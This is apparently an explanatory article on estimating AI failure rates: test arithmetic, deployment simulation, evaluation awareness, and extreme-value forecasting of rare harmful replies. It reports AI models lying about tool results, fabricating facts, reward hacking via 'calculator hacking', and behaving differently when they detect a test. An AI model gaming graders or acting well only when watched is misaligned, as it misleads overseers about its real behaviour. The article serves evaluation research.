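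More than one prior can also express "no opinion". After 3,000 clean tests, one common choice gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 3,002, while another gives 1 in 6,002. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, therefore advise people to put what they know into the prior. They also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. An airline that did so might set aside money for 1,000 wrong refunds in a million expected cancellations, although either of these priors predicts fewer than 350.

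This advice has a weakness when a company assesses its own product, because the people who choose the prior may also want the product released. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the result under a sceptical prior as well as the company's own.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Self-driving cars are the AI systems for which people have worked through this arithmetic most publicly. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, and *C* is the desired confidence, then the number of miles without a death is

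*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*.

With *C* at 95%, *n* is about 275 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since Americans drove about 92 million miles per death and three times that is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, so for them *n* is 3.9 million miles, which the same cars would cover in two months.

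Even 275 million miles without a death would only support a claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better would take much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars really killed 20% fewer people, the fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

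Driverless Future, a blog about self-driving cars, objected in 2016 that RAND had counted deaths, although several people may die in one crash and those deaths are not independent. Counting fatal crashes instead raises the figure from 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates in billions of miles rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That objection doesn't affect the 275 million, which RAND calculated without a bell curve, and it has little effect on the 5 billion, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have had about 43 deaths over that distance. It matters more for cars that are much safer than human drivers, because there might be hardly any deaths to count.

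Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven nearly as far as RAND's minimum. Its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver through June 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The company calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in roughly 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

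With so many crashes to compare, luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The choice of human benchmark matters more, because the 82% figure depends on it. Waymo's human benchmark works out to about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, while RAND's national figure was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. A higher benchmark is reasonable because city streets have more collisions per mile than rural highways, and police reports miss many minor injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

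This does not settle whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even if there had been no deaths in all 271 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above RAND's human rate of 1.09. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). That makes a lower death rate likely, but it is an inference from serious crashes to deaths.

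The record also came from deployment. Waymo could log hundreds of millions of miles because it was carrying paying passengers through ordinary traffic, so the public bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more.

### Asking the same question twice

The rule of three applies only to independent tests, and repeats of the same test may not be independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference repetition makes. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each task comes in four versions, making 544 prompts. The researchers, all from Google, gave each of 18 models every prompt six times.

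The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on all four versions of a task, four times each, the average fell to 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, shows where the drop comes from:

| Requirement | If every try were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Right once | | 97.8% |
| Right four times on the same prompt | 91.5% | 97.5% |
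| Right four times on all four versions | 70.1% | 92.4% |

Repeating the same prompt four times hardly lowered the score, because the model mostly failed the same prompts every time. Changing the prompt lowered it far more. In the 12 best models, failing one version of a task only weakly predicted failing another.

So the airline's 3,000 clean tests can be worth much less than they seem. Suppose the testers had only 750 different cancellations and ran each one four times. If the agent handles a given cancellation the same way every time, the testers have learned no more than they would have from 750 tests, and the bound is 1 in 250.

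Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between. If tests come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, then *n* tests are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between versions of a task in the 12 best models. If the airline had 750 cancellations in four wordings each, and its agent behaved similarly, the 3,000 tests would be worth between 1,875 and about 2,360. The bound would be somewhere between 1 in 625 and 1 in 790. Rewording a test is therefore much better than repeating it, though a new cancellation is better still. Repetition remains useful for finding tasks that the agent gets right only some of the time, which accounted for roughly half of the lost consistency across the 18 models.

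Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. On one spatial reasoning task, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. The airline should therefore not assume a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, even if another company made it.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the benchmark is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, and these percentages don't measure failure rates in everyday use. Individual people answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, but the researchers didn't ask them to answer each prompt 16 times, so they did not measure how consistent people are.

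### What an update does to old evidence

How far 3,000 clean tests of the old agent apply to an updated one depends on what the update changed, and the airline often doesn't know that.

Even a change that fixes a known fault may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume perfect fixes, although there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. In some large, old systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without failure.

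Suppose 2 of the 3,000 replays fail, and the engineers adjust the agent until all 3,000 pass. The clean rerun shows that they fixed the two failures without breaking the other 2,998 cases. It does not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because they adjusted the agent to pass those same cases. To show a rate that low, they need a clean run on 3,000 cancellations that they did not use while making the changes.

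Frequent updates also prevent evidence from accumulating. An airline that updates its agent every two weeks and runs 3,000 fresh tests each time will run 78,000 tests in a year. If they are all clean and the airline assumes that no update changed the failure rate, it can pool them and claim a failure rate below 1 in 26,000. Without that assumption, it can claim only a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the current version.

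A clean run also proves less when a company chose that version from many because it passed. An agent that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a company tests 20 such versions, it can expect about one to pass every test. If it releases that one and reports only its results, the reader will see a perfect record that was mostly luck. The company can guard against this by testing its chosen version again on new cases.

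With a prior, the airline can use evidence from the old version while allowing for the possibility that an update changed the agent's behavior. Suppose the old agent had an excellent record, and the airline believes there is a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault affecting 1 cancellation in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests of the new version, that chance falls to about 0.6% by Bayes' theorem. If the suspected fault affects only 1 cancellation in 100,000, the same tests reduce the chance only to 9.7%. If present, that rarer fault would cause about ten wrong refunds in a year with a million cancellations.

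## Making the tests resemble real use

The bounds on the airline's failure rate hold only if its tests are a random sample of what customers will ask, and most test suites are not. Distribution shift, a difference between the mix of scenarios in testing and the mix in use, can make a measured failure rate badly wrong even when every test result is correct.

Suppose the agent gets 1 in 10,000 simple cancellations wrong and 1 in 100 disputed ones. If half the cases in a test suite are disputes, the agent will fail about 1 test in 200. If only 1 in 100 real cancellations is a dispute, its failure rate in use will be about 1 in 5,000, 25 times lower. A suite with no disputes would give a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about half the true rate.

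### Why test prompts differ from real ones

Testers have good reasons to use unusual prompts. Requests for violent stories or help with fraud are a small part of what people ask a chatbot, so testers who want to study them write prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or collect ones that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has a set of this last kind, which it calls Challenging Prompts.

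Challenging prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but their results are a poor guide to how often a model fails in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares the company's scores on these prompts with what its models did in real ChatGPT conversations. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In real use, sexual content was the more common of the two, at about 110 replies per 100,000 compared with about 14 for violent content. For extremist content, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, while the rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

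Test prompts also tend to be tidier than real messages, and they often resemble exam questions. A model that detects these signs of a test may behave differently than it would with a customer.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues start from conversations that have already taken place. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
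2. Give each of these openings to the new model and have it write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
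5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The airline's 3,000 replayed cancellations are a small version of the first two steps. With this method, nobody has to imagine what users might ask, and a company can cover more scenarios by paying for more computing. People still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Settling the grading instructions and forecasts in advance stops the team from adjusting them to fit the outcome.

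The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using another AI model as the grader. Eleven categories concerned unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

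The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts are the main ones, and they were made after the release but without knowledge of the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

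Knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. Nine of the categories had matching challenging prompts, which gave 27 comparisons over three upgrades. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

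That is a small sample. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times. Three of the prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremist content, where every model scored zero, so the prompts gave no direction of change. Those misses still count against the prompts, because a suite that every model passes cannot show which model is worse.

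The forecast rates were also generally close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude method could achieve a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model.

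A harder baseline to improve on is the assumption that every rate will stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the score the team had registered. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't choose the better method for each category.

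Four of the categories show how much the forecasts varied in quality (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation forecast. The simulation also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by about half, but it rose by a fifth.

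The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 21 times too low. A manager relying on it would have thought the problem had almost gone, when it had tripled. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's audit later found it in a simulated release of that model, although it was absent from the older conversations. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

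The method also can't find behaviours that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a behaviour at about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a behaviour must occur at least once in about 67,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 200,000. An unlisted behaviour has to be more common to be discovered. For GPT-5.4, the team could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about 1 in 35,000, and only by assuming that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

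### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations changed after the release, or because the simulated conditions differed from the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two. They had the model regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were now the same as in real use, any difference from the actual rate had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, where only the conversations differed. The two errors multiply:

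forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

If the old conversations doubled the estimate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck, so a good forecast does not prove that the simulation is realistic.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this mismatch.

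The conversations mattered less, but that result comes from successive upgrades of one product over several months. The researchers warn against assuming it would hold after a big change in what a model can do. Even without a new model, the mix of conversations may drift. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but it still suggests testers should use the most recent conversations they have.

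### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it with GPT-5.2, using real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests.

First, they showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying the model out or doing homework.

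They also searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests.

The third measure was metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines this as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as wondering whether hidden checks will run later. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests. On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

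Replaying conversations doesn't help testers study situations that rarely occur. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wanted to know whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace in which another AI model played the user and supplied tool results. They then separated two possible clues that a model was being tested, the artificial surroundings and the task itself.

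To isolate the effect of the surroundings, they summarised tasks from the institute's own work with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and ran the same tasks in the simulated workplace. They then showed Anthropic's models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models could identify the test, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

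Better engineering can therefore hide a test's artificial surroundings, but it can't make an extraordinary task seem plausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. Souly and colleagues point out that such suspicion would do little to distort a test's results if the same task made the model equally suspicious in real use. Nobody can check this for tasks that no model yet does in real use.

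The institute found no sabotage. Across its scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. The models often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention doesn't mean they had settled on the belief that it was a test.

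Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models to sort 746 records of tests and real use, and scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors.

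The study also showed that such measurements can easily mislead. Questions that drew out one model's awareness worked poorly on another, which could lower a score by as much as 0.08. The style of the model that wrote the replies also affected the results. Every judge found conversations with Claude models more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and regenerating the last reply, or even the last nine messages, didn't remove this difference. It could affect deployment simulation when one company's model continues another's conversations. Williams and colleagues' comparison avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations.

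### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model knows it is being tested while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this when testing whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models, so a test they recognised would have made them look more impartial than they are.

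In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported the same pattern for covert harmful behaviour, which rose when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting small effects, in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise.

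The way a request is introduced can also make a model either more or less likely to comply. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. But calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

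A model's interpretation of a test's purpose may explain some of this. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting the same amount from every score.

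A high score for recognising tests does not show that a model will act on that recognition. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of awareness and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Some models were really recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers put real requests into that format and test questions into casual language, the accuracy of several of the models that had been better at detecting tests fell to about chance.

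*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Why silence about testing proves little

Counting only the runs in which the model never mentions a test may not solve the problem, because a model need not write down everything that influences its answer. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. In an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention the test.

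Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, examined whether models still behave differently in tests when their reasoning doesn't mention testing. They trained models to add optional labels to computer code more often in tests than in real use, then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. One model still used the labels 7% more in tests, and a smaller one 65% more. The experiment shows that removing mentions of testing can leave the behaviour in place, but it doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers trained it into the models deliberately.

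Training may also stop a model from mentioning the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of training, using a test in which it could falsify a log. Between a late stage of its capability training and its release, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to keep quiet about the grader.

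Comparing a model's behaviour in simulation and after release is more informative than counting how often it mentions being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it should misbehave more often after release than in accurate simulations of the same conversations. The last step of deployment simulation makes this comparison, but only for misbehaviour that the graders can recognise. For some categories, such as fabricated facts, the graders rely on the model's reasoning to show that it knew a statement was false. If future models reason less openly, the graders will miss more of these cases both before and after release.

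### Testers without access to private conversations

OpenAI can replay its users' conversations, but an outside auditor usually can't. An auditor could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

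Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat, a collection of public chats, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000". WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one.

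The method worked much worse for agent failures, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job, where errors were about 37 times larger than in other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, but hiding it from the graders raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

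An airline is in a better position than an auditor because it has its own customers' conversations. It can replay them on each new model its supplier offers, if its privacy rules allow this.

### What a replay leaves out

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent.

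Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model didn't have these resources.

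This is good evidence that simulation can work for agents, but a model did the judging, and the sessions came from employees whose code OpenAI could reconstruct. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a different route, because it doesn't include what the tools would have returned. Different routes are most likely on long tasks, where each choice affects the next.

Old conversations also can't include uses that a new ability will create. If the airline's current agent can't rebook a family across three carriers, few customers will ask it to, and replaying old conversations will reveal little about how a new agent handles such requests. The simulation also stops after a single reply, so it doesn't show how a customer would respond to a new agent that is more persuasive or quicker to issue refunds.

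Finally, a replay covers only the people and products whose conversations the company samples. OpenAI's study used ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on the models. People who choose temporary chats may well discuss more sensitive matters than other users. The researchers measured the real rates on the same filtered group, so even a perfect forecast would not show how the model behaves with anyone outside it.

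## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

Replaying real conversations can't measure failures much rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Running more tests lowers that limit only slowly, because of the rule of three.

Counting failures also wastes information, because it treats all passes alike. Suppose customers have two ways of asking the airline's agent for a refund they aren't owed. The agent grants the first request once in 1,000 tries and the second once in a million. A tester who tries each once will almost certainly record two passes, although the first request is 1,000 times more likely to succeed. Researchers have started to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, and to use near misses to forecast failures that no test has produced.

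### How close a prompt comes to a failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one run of the prompt produces a particular behaviour. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts people send.

Testers can measure an elicitation probability by running the prompt many times and counting the harmful responses. This is slow, since 100 runs give little information about probabilities far below 1%. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester who can see these probabilities can use a faster method, which is to choose a harmful sentence and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The product is the probability that the model will write exactly that sentence, and the tester can calculate it, however small, without the model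 ever writing the sentence.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three kinds of risk for a set of *n* prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if each prompt runs once.

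Worst-query risk matters most when people can reuse a prompt that works. Aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the runs are independent, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one failure, is 63%. With five million such prompts, it is more than 99%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even though no single prompt was likely to cause a failure.

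### Forecasting the worst prompt

A company can measure the worst prompt among 1,000, but it wants to know how bad the worst will be among the millions that arrive after release. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for such questions. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river records, and banks can use it to estimate value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of only three families of curves after suitable scaling, whatever the distribution of the individual values.

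Jones and colleagues assume that one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, applies to elicitation probabilities. They first convert each probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with *p*, and it spreads the probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. Under a Gumbel distribution, the chance that a score exceeds *x* is

1 − exp(−*ε*), where *ε* = exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*).

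Here *μ* sets the position of the curve and *β* its spread. For high scores *ε* is tiny, so 1 − exp(−*ε*) is almost equal to *ε*. The logarithm of the chance of exceeding *x* is therefore about −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, a straight line in *x*. The highest individual scores follow a line with the same slope if their maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution.

Let *ψ*ₙ be the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. The chance of exceeding it is 1/*n*, so ln(1/*n*) = −(*ψ*ₙ − *μ*)/*β*, which gives

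*ψ*ₙ = *μ* + *β* ln *n*.

Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln *p*ₙ = *C* / *n*ᵝ,

where *C* is the constant exp(−*μ*). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −ln *p*ₙ by the same amount.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 causes a failure with probability 0.001, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.01. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

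| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst | Probability of failure for the worst | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |

The probability itself rose tenfold in the first step, but it can't keep rising that fast, because it would reach 1 at 100,000 prompts. The same line also gives a behaviour frequency, the share of prompts that would cause a failure more than half the time, of about one in 47 million.

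If all the prompts followed this line, and not only the worst ones, running 1,000 of them once each would produce no failures about 93% of the time. Running 100,000 once each would produce about seven. A company could easily see no failures in testing and then several after release, even though neither the model nor the mix of prompts had changed.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, so a few unusual prompts can tilt it. They also expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy, without a proof. A language model's errors shrink predictably as its training grows, and they suggest that picking the worst of more and more prompts is a similar kind of optimisation. The case for the method therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

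### How well the forecasts did

The main experiments tested whether models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. For each of 19 topics, another AI model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers forecast the worst-query risk from a small sample of requests and compared the forecast with the true value in a much larger sample. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not been trained as assistants. These 2024 models are now several generations old.

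When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by more than a factor of 1,000. A manager who relies on a single forecast risks an error of that size.

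The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate the risk. The gap in accuracy was much wider for behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average and the log-normal ones by a factor of at least 2,000. The log-normal method fits its curve mostly to scores from ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the worst ones.

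These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers ran each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times and looked for a telltale word anywhere in the reply. In some cases, no request in the small sample produced the word more than half the time, but at least one in the larger sample did. The forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

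The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. However, a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

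The study's forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the samples they were based on. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but checking that would take billions of prompts. The small and large samples also came from the same source, so the study shows how risk grows with the amount of use when the kind of use stays the same.

### Measuring rare replies with an unsafe copy

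Forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities for the prompts in the sample, and running each prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs less in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show why it was needed, they gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and collected 10,000 replies to each request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000. The corresponding figures were 1.6% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3% and 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

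Those percentages depend heavily on the AI model that judged the replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the tested model never does anything wrong. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A tester who uses this method should have people read the flagged replies.

The cheaper method is importance sampling, which has four steps:

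1. Make an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful replies. The researchers did this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote.
2. Run the prompt on the altered copy and pick out the harmful replies.
3. Weight each of them by how likely the original model was to write it, divided by how likely the altered copy was.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs.

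Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100,000 runs and the altered copy gives it once in ten. In 500 runs, the copy will produce it about 50 times. Because the copy gives the reply 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The total is 0.005 failures in 500 runs, or 1 in 100,000. The original model would probably have produced none in 500 runs.

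The altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it gives harmful replies that the original would almost never write, those replies get weights close to zero and the runs are wasted. If it rarely fails in the way the original does, most estimates will be too low. The researchers therefore kept the copy close to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary runs while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and they could measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 runs.

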